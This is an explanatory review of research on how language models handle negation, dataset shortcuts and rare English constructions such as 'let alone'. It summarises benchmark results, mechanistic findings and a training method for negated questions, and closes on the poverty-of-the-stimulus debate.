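Models fine-tuned on MNLI-style data still label too many sentence pairs as entailment. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), the standard fine-tuned models gave that label to 94.7% of HANS pairs, although it is correct for only half. They were therefore right on at most about 11% of the non-entailment pairs. But people now mostly use large language models by giving them instructions, without fine-tuning them for the task.

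In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight large models in this way. They built new examples from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026, to rule out that the models had seen them before. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, and volunteers checked the labels. The hypotheses in 168 pairs imitated MNLI's style, while those in another 148 avoided its best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions.

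They then deleted all the nouns, which removes much of the meaning but leaves words such as "not" in place. To compare the models, they calculated how much of each one's advantage over guessing survived:

share retained = (accuracy after deletion − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

All eight models retained more on the MNLI-style pairs (50% to 75%) than on the cue-free pairs (37% to 57%). When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removed "not", "no" and "never", all seven models they tested retained more on the cue-free pairs (62% to 74%) than on the MNLI-style pairs (42% to 59%). Large language models can evidently use the same cues as the earlier fine-tuned models, even on text they have never seen.

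The models rarely need the cues, however. With the sentences intact, they scored 93% to 98% on the cue-free pairs, at most five points below their scores on the MNLI-style pairs. BERT had much more trouble with HANS, but half of the HANS pairs contain a cue that points to the wrong answer, whereas the new pairs only lack cues. Most of the new pairs also had only one volunteer checking them, and the cue-free hypotheses were longer.

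Large models can also learn new shortcuts from further training. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, fine-tuned three sizes of the language model OLMo-2 on facts from Wikipedia. Each subject area, such as places or creative works, had its own grammatical patterns. The models scored 92% to 94% on facts phrased in their subject's usual pattern, but 40% to 51% on the same kind of fact phrased in another subject's pattern, where the largest model did worst. Replacing key words with their opposites while keeping the usual pattern hardly lowered the scores, so the models relied more on the pattern than on the meaning.

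Shaib and colleagues created that correlation on purpose. They also tested for the effect in models they had not fine-tuned, using natural language inference prompts with some words replaced by synonyms. When the prompt's pattern came from another subject area, the score of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model fell from 0.61 to 0.46, while that of the much larger Llama-4-Maverick fell only from 0.84 to 0.81.

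## Negation in language models from BERT to 2026

In many kinds of English text, more than a fifth of sentences contain a negative, so language models trained on such text get many examples of the word "not". But since 2019, researchers have found that these models often answer as if the word were not there.

### From BERT to instruction tuning

Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, tested BERT on negation using the format it was trained on, guessing missing words. The test compared the probabilities BERT gave to a true and a false ending for sentences such as "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___". Two versions of BERT favored the true ending in every affirmative sentence and in none of the negative ones. For example, they rated "bird" as more probable than "tree" in both robin sentences.

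The sentences came from a 1983 experiment on people, which found that an early electrical response in the brain, about 0.4 seconds after a word, was also insensitive to negation.

People seldom write that a robin is not a tree, because nobody would think it was one. Ettinger therefore added 16 items from a later experiment, including some written to sound natural. On natural negative sentences, such as "Most smokers find that quitting is not very easy", the larger BERT favored the true ending every time. On less natural ones, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very bad", it never did. Each result apparently rests on only eight sentences, but they suggest that BERT failed completely on sentences like the one about the robin partly because people rarely write them.

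Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, tested negation on a larger scale by adding "not" or a similar word to more than 40,000 fill-in-the-blank facts. BERT completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". For most kinds of fact, negation hardly changed the models' ranking of possible answers, though the top answer changed more often. In the largest group of facts, the larger BERT kept the same top answer 45% of the time, and in one case it changed its answer for the owner of Lexus from Toyota to Ferrari when the sentence was negated.

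Kassner and Schütze, who suspected that negated sentences were too rare in the training text, trained a BERT from scratch on a small artificial language with as many negative sentences as positive ones. The language had 200 subjects and ten pairs of opposite adjectives, so if "x is good" was true, "x is not bad" was also true. For 30% of the subjects, the training text had only the positive or only the negative sentences, and the model had to infer the others.

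A model trained to fill in blanks in equal numbers of positive and negative sentences was right on about 90% of its training sentences but only about 20% of new ones. After further training to label sentences as true or false, it quickly learned to label every new sentence correctly. Balanced data was therefore not enough for this model to learn how "not" works by filling in blanks.

In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) tested the next generation of models, including the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. One task was to continue sentences such as "Ibuprofen isn't a type of". Larger versions of GPT-Neo gave wrong continuations, such as "medicine", more often than smaller ones. If the prompt first stated the positive fact, the models tended to repeat it, and errors rose sharply.

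On natural language inference with negation, model size made almost no difference, and most models scored below chance. Only recent models with instruction tuning, which is further training to follow instructions, scored above chance. However, earlier researchers had found that similar models given no worked examples also scored close to chance on ordinary inference, so some of these models may have failed to understand the task rather than the negation.

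### Repeating the original answer in 2026

Current models follow instructions well, but many still mishandle simple negated questions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built pairs of prompts such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" They took the original prompts from six test sets covering facts, reasoning and questions about images. They then negated each one with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". They used a language model to filter the pairs for grammar, clarity and meaning, which left 105,048 of 126,756.

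Yoon and colleagues then looked only at cases where a model had answered the original question correctly. The table shows how often the model gave the same answer to the negated question, for which almost any other answer would have been right.

| Model | Repeated the answer, average | Lowest on any test set | Highest on any test set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% | 22.5% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% | 26.3% | 65.1% |
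| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.1% | 33.8% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% | 38.6% | 68.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% | 41.7% | 68.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54.0% | 34.7% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% | 33.6% | 85.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% | 56.7% | 86.5% |

Llama and OLMo cannot process images, so their figures cover four test sets. The three Gemma models improved with size, unlike the models of 2023. But the two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, did no better than the 27-billion-parameter Gemma.

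When the models changed their answers, 87% to 98% of the new answers were of the right kind, such as another city. Repetition was more common when a model was more confident of its original answer, though the strength of this pattern varied between models. It was also more common when the original answer was the model's most frequent reply to negated questions of that type. For example, a model that usually answers such questions with "Paris" is more likely to repeat it when the question is about France.

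The wording of the questions probably exaggerates the failure. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a listener might take the "not" for a slip and answer "Madrid". "What is never the capital of India?" is even odder. The checks did not remove such questions because the checking model was instructed to accept grammatical questions even if they would be unusual in conversation. The repetition rates of 37% to 71% are therefore a poor estimate of how often the models misread negation in ordinary use.

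A model that treated "not" as a mistake might do so more readily when it was confident in the answer, which would explain the effect of confidence. But this would not explain why a model repeats an answer more often when that answer is its most common reply to other negated questions. This second effect is better evidence that the models search for an alternative and fail to find one.

### Models register "not" but often fail to act on it

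A model can respond to negation internally without changing its answer. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Language Models Process Negation*, using six models of about seven billion parameters without instruction tuning. They wrote 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". For each prompt they compared the model's scores for two possible next words, here "frog" and "dog".

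A model was accurate on a prompt if the right word had the higher score. It was sensitive to the negation if adding "not" moved the scores in the right direction:

score(dog) − score(frog) is larger with "not" than without it

Suppose a model prefers "frog" to "dog" by five points in the positive prompt and by one point in the negative prompt. The smaller gap shows that the model is sensitive to the negation, but it still answers "frog" in the negative prompt, which is wrong.

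| Model | Accuracy, positive prompts | Accuracy, negative prompts | Sensitivity to negation | Negative prompts, late attention disabled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

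Accuracy on the negative prompts was close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the models were not guessing, because sensitivity was 95% to 98%. The scores almost always moved in the right direction, though often not far enough. When Zhou and colleagues used several right and wrong words for each prompt instead of one, accuracy on negative prompts rose to between 53% and 64%, still far below accuracy on positive ones.

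The last column comes from an experiment on attention, the part of the network that carries information from one word's position to another. Zhou and colleagues suspected that attention in the later layers was promoting words associated with "amphibian" regardless of the "not". From a chosen layer onwards, they let the last position in the prompt draw only on itself and a marker at the start of the text. This raised accuracy on negative prompts by 8 to 21 percentage points, while accuracy on positive prompts changed little. The figures may be slightly too high because they come from the layer that worked best on these same prompts. About a third of the answers to negative prompts were still wrong, so late attention explains only part of the failure.

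This bias may arise early in pretraining. Zhou and colleagues tested copies of OLMo 2 saved during pretraining, in order. Accuracy on negative prompts fell steeply at first, then rose and leveled off, though the model was sensitive to negation from an early stage. This was probably because the model first learned that "amphibian" goes with "frog", which made it more consistently wrong on negative prompts, and only later learned to correct for "not".

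### Two accounts of what goes wrong

Zhou and colleagues also traced how the models produce correct answers. In Llama 3.1, information about "not" reaches the position of the negated word within the first few of the 32 layers. Attention in the middle layers then passes on something like the meaning of the whole negated phrase. The output at this stage favors "solid" for "not gas" and "inland" for "not located near the ocean".

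They call this construction, and contrast it with suppression, in which the model gives less weight to words related to the negated concept. Using another language model as the judge, they found signs of construction in more than 80% of prompts and of suppression in more than 30%. The comparison may favor construction because far more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia", which makes a match easier to find.

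Yoon and colleagues describe the process differently. In Gemma 3 12B, "not" acts mainly through the words that name the type of answer, such as "the capital of". At the end of the prompt, it changes the model's internal state in a similar way whatever the question. Subtracting the average change restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

This signal has three effects in the later layers. Attention heads that would have retrieved "Madrid" attend less to the word "Spain". Other heads strengthen the general concept of a city, and certain neurons promote a particular alternative, such as "Paris". These neurons tend to promote the same few alternatives whatever the original answer was, which explains why a model has trouble when the answer it has to avoid is the one they usually promote.

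The same changes were weaker when Gemma repeated the original answer. In one attention head, attention to the word that identifies the answer fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model changed its answer successfully, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it did not. Doubling the change in the selected neurons made the model give a different answer in 41% of the failed cases.

The evidence from other models is weaker. Subtracting the negation signal also restored many original answers in the smallest Gemma, but had a small effect in Qwen3.5 and almost none in Llama 3.1 at the layer tested. Qwen and Llama may represent negation in some other form.

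Zhou and colleagues blame a separate shortcut that overrides negation, while Yoon and colleagues blame the weakness of the correction itself. The two explanations are compatible, because the model's answer depends on which influence is stronger. Both imply that the model detects "not".

### Training a stronger correction

Yoon and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). (Logits are the scores that a model turns into probabilities.) The method sets target scores for each negated question by exaggerating the change that negation already makes:

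target = original scores + β × (negated scores − original scores)

When β = 1, the target is the model's current scores for the negated question. The method raises β until another answer outscores the original one by α × m, where m is the original answer's lead over the second-highest-scoring answer to the ordinary question. The required margin therefore grows with the model's confidence in its original answer.

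Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 4 on the ordinary question, and "Madrid" scores 7 and "Paris" 6 on the negated one. "Madrid" originally leads by 6, so if α is 0.5, "Paris" must lead by 3 in the target. This requires a β of 1.8, which gives "Paris" 7.6 and "Madrid" 4.6. If "Madrid" had scored 7 on the ordinary question and negation had changed both scores by the same amounts as before, the required lead would be only 1.5. "Paris" would already lead by 2 on the negated question, so the method would leave the negated scores unchanged.

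Training moves the model towards these targets and penalizes any change in its answers to ordinary questions. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B this way on PopQA, the simplest of their sets of factual questions. The model's repetition rate fell from 41.9% to 3.5% on new PopQA questions, and from 53.1% to 15.0% on the other five test sets, which it had not trained on. More than 97% of the changed answers were still of the right kind, and the average score on four general tests fell only from 78.0% to 77.7%.

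Other training methods reduced repetition as much or more, but with side effects. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, cut repetition on the other five sets to 0.8%, but nearly half of the changed answers were no longer of the right kind. Ordinary fine-tuning on alternative answers cut it to 13.5%, but the model then often gave the same few replies. The most common reply in each category made up 61% of answers on average, compared with 20% before training and 24% with ALiT.

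ALiT helped less in the hardest cases, where the original answer was also the model's most common reply to negated questions. In these cases, the share of answers that changed rose only from 34.2% to 40.2%, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 18.8%.

### Negation in questions about probability

Questions about what is certain, probable or possible are another way to study the problem, because the same negation can take several forms. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models 14,320 such yes/no questions. For example, "Savir must be at the party" implies that Savir will probably be there, but "Savir might be at the party" does not.

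Many models leaned towards "yes" or "no" regardless of the question. Hasan and colleagues therefore measured each model's accuracy separately on questions where "yes" is right and questions where "no" is right, and used the lower of the two as its score. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.5. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 0.5, and the best, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.675.

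Most of this weakness is unrelated to negation, since only ten models scored above 0.5 even on the questions without it. Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning where possible, so the results reflect quick answers.

Accuracy varied with how the same question was negated. It averaged 52.3% when the question began "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", but 33.6% when it began "Is it not correct that" or "Is it not valid to conclude that". Accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 78.1% to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7.

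These low scores probably reflect ambiguous questions rather than a failure to understand "not". In everyday English, "Is it not correct that you were there?" invites the answer "yes" from someone who was there. A model that reads the question this way gets it wrong, because the test uses the literal reading. Sonnet answered "yes" to 84.5% of the "not" questions, compared with 23.5% of those with "incorrect" or "invalid". Hasan and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity, but it may not explain everything. Accuracy was 56.5% on questions that began "Is it not probable that", which can also invite agreement, but only 29.2% on those that began "Does it not follow that".

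### "Should" and "should not"

A model's judgment of an action should not depend on the wording of the question, even when there may be no agreed right answer. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tested this with 14 dilemmas and 16 models. In one dilemma, a repairman cannot afford surgery for his daughter and could easily rob a store. One prompt asked the model to agree or disagree that he should rob it, and a separate prompt asked it to agree or disagree that he should not.

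Elkins and Chun tested four small open models (one to four billion parameters), which agreed with about 24% of proposals that an action "should" be taken and about 23% of proposals that it "should not", as if the "not" made no difference. Because Elkins and Chun counted disagreement with "should not" as endorsement of the action, they reported endorsement rates of 24% for "should" and 77% for "should not".

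The other 12 models, which are larger, changed less. Endorsement rose from 25% to 34% among the American models and fell from 37% to 21% among the Chinese ones. Grok 4.1 was more consistent with reasoning than without it. The gap between its highest and lowest endorsement rates averaged 0.20 with reasoning and 0.47 without, though the comparison covers four wordings, two of which changed more than just the negation.

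Disagreeing with "He should not rob the store" does not necessarily mean endorsing the robbery. To check the measure, two people read 198 of the responses, including the models' explanations. Of the 102 responses that the measure had counted as endorsements, 39 (38%) were not endorsements, and in 25 of those 39 the explanation opposed the action. Some of the contradictions may have arisen because the models had to give their decision before their reasons.

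For simple negation, the correction reverses the direction of the change. Averaged over all 16 models, the agree/disagree measure rises from about 28% with "should" to just over 41% with "should not", whereas Elkins and Chun's estimate of genuine support, based on the human labels, falls from 34% to 26%. The small models are inconsistent, since in nearly a third of their sampled responses the decision contradicted the explanation. But the sharp rise in endorsement is partly a product of the scoring.

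A companion audit, *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), collected 39,975 decisions from 23 models and found that some models endorsed an action 80% to 97% of the time when the prompt said "should not". It too counts disagreement with "should not" as endorsement, so its most extreme figures are probably too high.

### Does rarity explain the failures?

Kassner and Schütze suggest that models handle negation badly because their training text has too little of it, as do Truong and colleagues. This explanation is hard to defend if it means too few occurrences of "not". The word is among the most common in English, and the models that Zhou and colleagues tested responded to it in at least 95% of cases. Those models made mistakes because links such as the one between "amphibian" and "frog" often outweighed that response.

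A narrower version of the rarity argument is more plausible. A language model learns about "not" mainly from places where the word affects what comes next, and these may be much rarer than the word. These places correspond to the label-changing negations in task datasets, which were only a small part of the negations in QNLI and QQP.

The way people use negation makes models more likely to ignore it. Writers usually deny something that a reader might believe, such as that a whale is a fish or that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The word after "not" is therefore often one that readers already associate with the subject, and a model that ignores "not" and predicts an associated word will do well on such sentences. Training often strengthens the link between Spain and Madrid, but rarely teaches the model to break that link after "not".

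Several results fit this explanation. Ettinger found that BERT could handle negation in natural sentences but not in unnatural ones, although the sample was tiny. The early dip in OLMo 2's accuracy would be expected if the data supports associations strongly and corrections weakly. Yoon and colleagues found more repetition when a model was confident of a fact, perhaps because the training text had mentioned that fact more often. Their training method, which used only questions where negation has to change the answer, also helped on five test sets that the model had not trained on.

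Another possible explanation for the success of that training is that ALiT strengthens an existing ability, whatever made that ability weak, since it exaggerates a response the model already has. Fine-tuning can show that a model is able to learn from decisive examples, but not how many of them the pretraining text contained.

Kassner and Schütze's artificial language is the strongest evidence against the narrower version. Half of its sentences were negative, and "not" determined which adjective could follow, so examples where negation mattered were common. BERT memorized these sentences but did not learn a rule it could apply to new ones. They blame the training task, because a model that fills in blanks relies on the most similar sentences it has seen, and the sentence most similar to a negative one is often its positive counterpart, which has the wrong word in the blank. On this view,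 more examples would not be enough without a different training objective, such as labeling sentences true or false.

How far this applies to current models is uncertain. The artificial language was small enough to memorize easily, whereas a model trained on trillions of words cannot memorize every negated sentence and benefits more from learning a general rule. Corpus counts do not resolve the uncertainty, because they record how often "not" occurs rather than how often it determines the next word. Researchers could estimate how often it does by deleting "not" from ordinary sentences and measuring how often a good model then predicts the following words less well. A more direct test would be to train models on texts that have the same number of negatives but differ in the share that determine the next word.

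## How language models learn some rare phenomena anyway

Researchers have already run experiments of this kind on other parts of English. They remove a construction from a training corpus, train a model on the rest, and compare it with a model trained on the full text. The results are the strongest evidence against the 2017 argument, because language models learn some constructions that are far rarer than negation and hardly affect the average loss.

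### Rare phrases in trillions of words

One such construction is "let alone", as in "He doesn't like shrimp, let alone squid". In *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) counted it and three similar phrases in the training data of OLMo 3, an open language model. "Let alone" occurs 4,261 times per billion tokens, or about once every 235,000 tokens. If a model's loss on the word after every "let alone" rose by 1, its average loss would rise by only 0.000004. By the reasoning of Ettinger and colleagues, a phrase this rare is not worth learning.

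However, how well a model learns a phrase also depends on the absolute number of examples. At OLMo 3's rate, 100 million tokens contain about 430 instances of "let alone", and a trillion contain 4.3 million. A batch of a million tokens contains four on average, so the phrase slightly influences nearly every training step. Optimizers such as Adam and Muon also reduce the disadvantage of rare words. The importance of the absolute number fits PAC theory, in which the required sample grows in proportion to 1/p. Developers of large models have collected enough text to supply many examples even when p is tiny.

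The other three phrases also have ordinary uses, such as "much less expensive". Scivetti and colleagues therefore checked 100 instances of each phrase from COCA, a large corpus of American English. The last column below is approximate because it applies the shares they found in COCA to OLMo 3's data.

| Phrase | Per billion tokens in OLMo 3's data | Share that are the construction | Constructions per trillion tokens |
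|---|---:|---:|---:|
| let alone | 4,261 | 100% | 4.3 million |
| much less | 8,671 | 44% | 3.8 million |
| not to mention | 3,862 | 38% | 1.5 million |
| never mind | 807 | 31% | 0.25 million |

### Learning "a beautiful five days" without examples

A model can also learn about a rare construction from more common ones. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) tested this with phrases such as "a beautiful five days". These are odd because "a" does not normally go with a plural noun and the number usually comes before the adjective, as in "five beautiful days".

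They trained small transformers on the BabyLM corpus, which has 100 million words of speech, subtitles, books and simple articles. That is about as much language as a person encounters by early adolescence. They found 2,448 instances of the construction, in about 0.02% of the corpus's 11.5 million utterances.

The test used 2,027 phrases that people had rated as acceptable and that did not occur in the corpus. Each had four damaged versions, one with the adjective and number swapped and three with the article, adjective or number missing. The researchers scored each version as follows:

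score = (1/n) × ln(model's probability for the phrase / product of its tokens' frequencies)

Here n is the number of tokens. Dividing by the frequencies keeps a phrase from scoring well just because its words are common. A model got an item right only if the correct version outscored all four damaged ones, which would happen 6.25% of the time by chance.

Models trained on the full corpus were right about 70% of the time. When Misra and Mahowald removed every instance they had found and trained new models, accuracy fell to 47%. The new models still had nearly two-thirds of the original models' advantage over guessing. Simple models that only count sequences of two or four words scored 0% even with the full corpus.

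The search could have missed some instances, though it found 17 of 18 in a final check by hand. To test whether a few missed instances could explain the result, the researchers replaced 300 of the instances with a scrambled version, such as "a ninety whopping pages", and left the others in place. The models trained on this data did hardly any better on the scrambled order than models that had never seen it.

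In another experiment, they replaced every instance of the construction with a word order that English never uses, as in "ninety whopping a pages". Models trained on this data scored 37% on the invented order and about 43% on the real construction, which they had not seen. They had evidently learned more about the real construction from the rest of the English text than about the invented one from some 2,400 examples.

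Misra and Mahowald removed other phrases along with the construction to find out which parts of English helped models learn it. Scores fell when they removed phrases that treat a plural amount as a single thing, such as "a few days" and "six months is a long time". Scores also fell when they removed text until adjectives and numbers were equally common after "a" or "an", where adjectives are about 15 times as common in the full corpus. Removing phrases such as "the usual forty dollars fine" had almost no effect, although these look the most like the construction. Removing a large random part of the corpus lowered scores less than removing the helpful phrases did, so the loss of text was not the main cause.

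These removals mattered less when the construction itself stayed in the corpus. When it did stay, models trained on the half of its instances with more varied words generally gave new instances higher scores than models trained on the more repetitive half.

### How far indirect evidence goes

Misra and Mahowald had to guess which phrases might be related, but Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, searched for them automatically. They trained models with 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and tested them on 15 grammatical phenomena from BLiMP, a standard set of minimal pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. For each phenomenon, they estimated how much each training sentence had contributed to the model's preference for the grammatical sentences. They then excluded the sentences that contained the phenomenon and treated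 the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences as indirect evidence for it.

In one test pair, patients who can sell a couch "didn't investigate themselves" in one sentence and "didn't investigate itself" in the other. The model has to match the pronoun to "patients" rather than the nearer word "couch". A sentence that helped was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a plural subject and a matching pronoun but no distracting noun phrase like "some couch".

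Dai and colleagues then removed the indirect evidence and retrained the models. In all five models they had started from, accuracy on every phenomenon fell further than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The influential sentences were also typically 4.7 times as likely as random ones to share part of the phenomenon's structure.

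However, indirect evidence is not always enough. Even models trained on the full corpus scored only 55% on one phenomenon and 31% on another, where guessing would give 50%. Removing direct examples generally reduced accuracy most on phenomena that the models had already learned poorly, so it may have disturbed a weak preference rather than a grammatical rule. The handwritten filters may also have missed some direct examples.

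*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a negative result, in which Oba and colleagues added invented words to the training text. If a model saw an invented word directly before "loves herself", it learned that the word goes with "herself". If other words came in between, as in "helping the child loves herself", it did not apply what it had seen to the simpler sentence. The two studies may have reached opposite results because the related sentences here had to teach the model a fact about one new word, whereas "a beautiful five days" is built from familiar words and common patterns.

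### "Let alone": form without meaning

Misra and Mahowald tested only whether models recognize the right form of a construction, but a reader also has to understand what it means. For example, "I couldn't lift the blue crate, let alone the red crate" implies that the red crate is heavier.

In *Unpacking Let Alone*, Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) tested whether models learn the form and meaning of "let alone". Their models had 97 million parameters and were trained on the BabyLM corpus, where the phrase occurs fewer than 300 times. To test form, they made three changes that are acceptable with "and" but not with "let alone", such as changing "I couldn't lift" to "I could lift". A model was right if the change lowered its score for the "let alone" sentence more than for the "and" sentence. It had to be right with the sentence's two colors in both orders, so guessing would give 25%.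 The models scored 88% to 99%.

Removing "let alone" and the three similar phrases from the corpus left the form scores above 90%. Removing every sentence with "let", or every sentence with "alone", lowered two of the three scores to 6% or less, so the models were apparently using what they knew about the separate words. The third score, for the change that removes "not", was still 63% when the models had seen neither "let" nor "alone". Part of the high score on that test must come from something other than knowledge of "let alone", possibly from how "and" behaves in negative sentences. Using a different method, Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) also found in *BabyLM's First Constructions* that models trained on this little text represent many constructions, including some that look alike on the surface.

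The models scored 4.9% on the test of meaning, which required them to prefer "The red crate is heavier" to "The blue crate is heavier" more strongly after "let alone" than after "and". A model can score below the 25% expected by chance if its slight preferences depend only on the colors, because it would always be right in one order and wrong in the other, which scores 0. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, chose the right sentence 94% of the time when asked directly.

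In the 2026 study, Scivetti and colleagues suspected that crates of different colors made the test unnecessarily hard, since nothing about a color suggests weight. They wrote new items with an obvious scale, such as "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one", and tested 36 models. For each item they measured:

preference = ln p("… is easier …") − ln p("… is harder …")

In one follow-up sentence, lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one; in the other, it is harder. Any model that has learned something about rocks should favor "easier", so a model was counted as right only if it favored "easier" more strongly after "let alone" than after "or". Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

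The table shows average results over the four phrases for the Pythia models, which come in eight sizes trained on the same text.

| Parameters | Form | Meaning |
|---|---:|---:|
| 70 million | 95.7% | 51.1% |
| 160 million | 98.0% | 36.2% |
| 410 million | 99.4% | 52.0% |
| 1 billion | 97.5% | 71.3% |
| 1.4 billion | 96.7% | 56.9% |
| 2.8 billion | 96.4% | 86.7% |
| 6.9 billion | 98.6% | 82.3% |
| 12 billion | 96.3% | 96.5% |

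Even the smallest Pythia model had learned the form. Across all the model families, most models with fewer than about 400 million parameters scored near or below chance on meaning, and larger ones generally did better. During its training, Pythia 12B also reached its best scores on form early and learned the meaning much later, while its general world knowledge was still improving.

The number of examples does not explain these differences. "Let alone" appeared roughly 750,000 times in each Pythia model's training, but the model with 160 million parameters did not learn what it means. OLMo 3 7B was trained on about six trillion tokens, which would include some 25 million examples of the phrase, yet it scored 79.9% on "let alone", below the 89.0% of the similarly sized Pythia 6.9B. When Scivetti and colleagues analyzed model size and amount of training data together, only size had a statistically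 significant effect.

This also complicates the 2026 paper's claim that models trained on a human amount of text fail to learn the meaning. The smallest training set in that paper's list of models has about three billion tokens, so the claim rests on the 2025 results. The 2025 models were small and had little training data, and similarly small models usually failed even with hundreds of billions of tokens. A larger model trained on 100 million words might do better, though it might also just memorize the text.

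The high scores on meaning also call for caution, because the test counts a model as correct whenever "let alone" moves its preference in the right direction, however slightly. The measure of sensitivity to negation in the previous section has the same limitation. Pythia 12B clearly responds to the meaning of "let alone", but it might still answer a question about the two rocks incorrectly.

### Rare words in ordinary grammar

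Sentences can also be unusual because their words are rare. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) rebuilt all 67 types of minimal pair in BLiMP with common, rare and very rare words. The very rare ones occur about 16 to 160 times per billion words. One pair contrasts "this taxonomy alters these dealerships" with the ungrammatical "this taxonomy alters this dealerships".

The seven models, which had about 4 billion to 72 billion parameters, assigned much lower probabilities to sentences with rarer words but preferred the grammatical sentence almost as often. From common to very rare words, accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points for Qwen2.5 7B, 2.6 for Gemma 4 31B, and amounts in between for the others. The rule that "these" needs a plural noun apparently applies to almost any noun a model can recognize as plural.

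Accuracy fell much more when the answer depended on knowledge of a particular word. To reject "Splicers weren't flounced", a model must have learned that "flounce" does not normally take an object. On one set of pairs like this, average accuracy was 14 points lower with very rare words than with common ones. The drop was 10 points on another set, which tested whether the model had learned that a word such as "bhikkhuni" (a Buddhist nun) refers to a man or a woman.

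Rare words even improved accuracy on some kinds of agreement. When a relative clause separated the subject from its verb, accuracy was 9 points higher with very rare words. White and Arase suggest that common words can provide misleading cues, and that a model has to rely on the endings when the words are rare.

Some of the losses may be due to the sentences themselves. Three native speakers judged a sample of the pairs. For the contrasts on which models had become worse, the speakers could not decide on 16% of pairs with common words and 33% of pairs with very rare ones, often because they did not know a word. When they did decide, their accuracy fell from 98% to 88%. When White and Arase kept only the pairs that at least two of the three speakers had judged as intended, the models' loss on these contrasts shrank from 6.7 points to 4.2.

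"Very rare" is also relative to the amount of training text. A word that occurs 16 times per billion words appears 16,000 times in a trillion. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tested models on words they had seen only a few times. It used eight kinds of small model, each trained once on 10 million words and once on 100 million. A large language model wrote sentences with words from the training text, and the researchers swapped words between sentences to make incorrect ones, such as "The boat is sleeping on the mat".

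They compared words that occurred more than 512 times with the rarest group in each test:

| Task | Drop in accuracy, 10 million words | Drop in accuracy, 100 million words |
|---|---:|---:|
| Choose the word that fits the meaning | 32 points | 29 points |
| Choose the right form, such as "sleep" or "sleeping" | 20 points | 18 points |
| Make subjects, verbs, pronouns and determiners agree | 13 points | 8 points |

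Performance dropped most on meaning and least on agreement, much as in FreqBLiMP. The models still did better than chance on words that appeared only once in their training data. A model may be able to learn something from a single example, or it may infer part of a word's meaning from its pieces, as a person might with "unsinkable".

Models trained on the larger corpus also did better on the rarest words, even when those words had occurred equally often in both corpora. The extra 90 million words gave the models no more examples of these words, so they must have helped by teaching the models more about the rest of the language. The models could also make better use of the examples they had. When Algayres and colleagues placed a training sentence containing the rare word before the test sentence, accuracy on meaning rose by about five points on average for words that had occurred fewer than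 eight times.

### The comparison with children

Ettinger and colleagues compared NLP systems unfavorably with young children, citing two studies from a long debate about how people learn grammar. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) describes both studies.

The debate concerns questions such as "Will the man who did read the book leave?" The corresponding statement, "The man who did read the book will leave", has two auxiliary verbs, "did" and "will". English speakers move the main clause's auxiliary, "will", to the front. A child who had heard only simpler questions could instead conclude that the first auxiliary moves, which would give "Did the man who read the book will leave?"

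Crain and Nakayama tested children aged three to five in 1987, and those older than about four and a half consistently used the correct rule. Legate and Yang estimated in 2002 that fewer than 0.1% of the sentences adults address to children could rule out the wrong rule. Many linguists have concluded that children must be born with some knowledge of how grammar works, because if the input fits several rules and children all arrive at the same one, something other than the input must be guiding them. This is called the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

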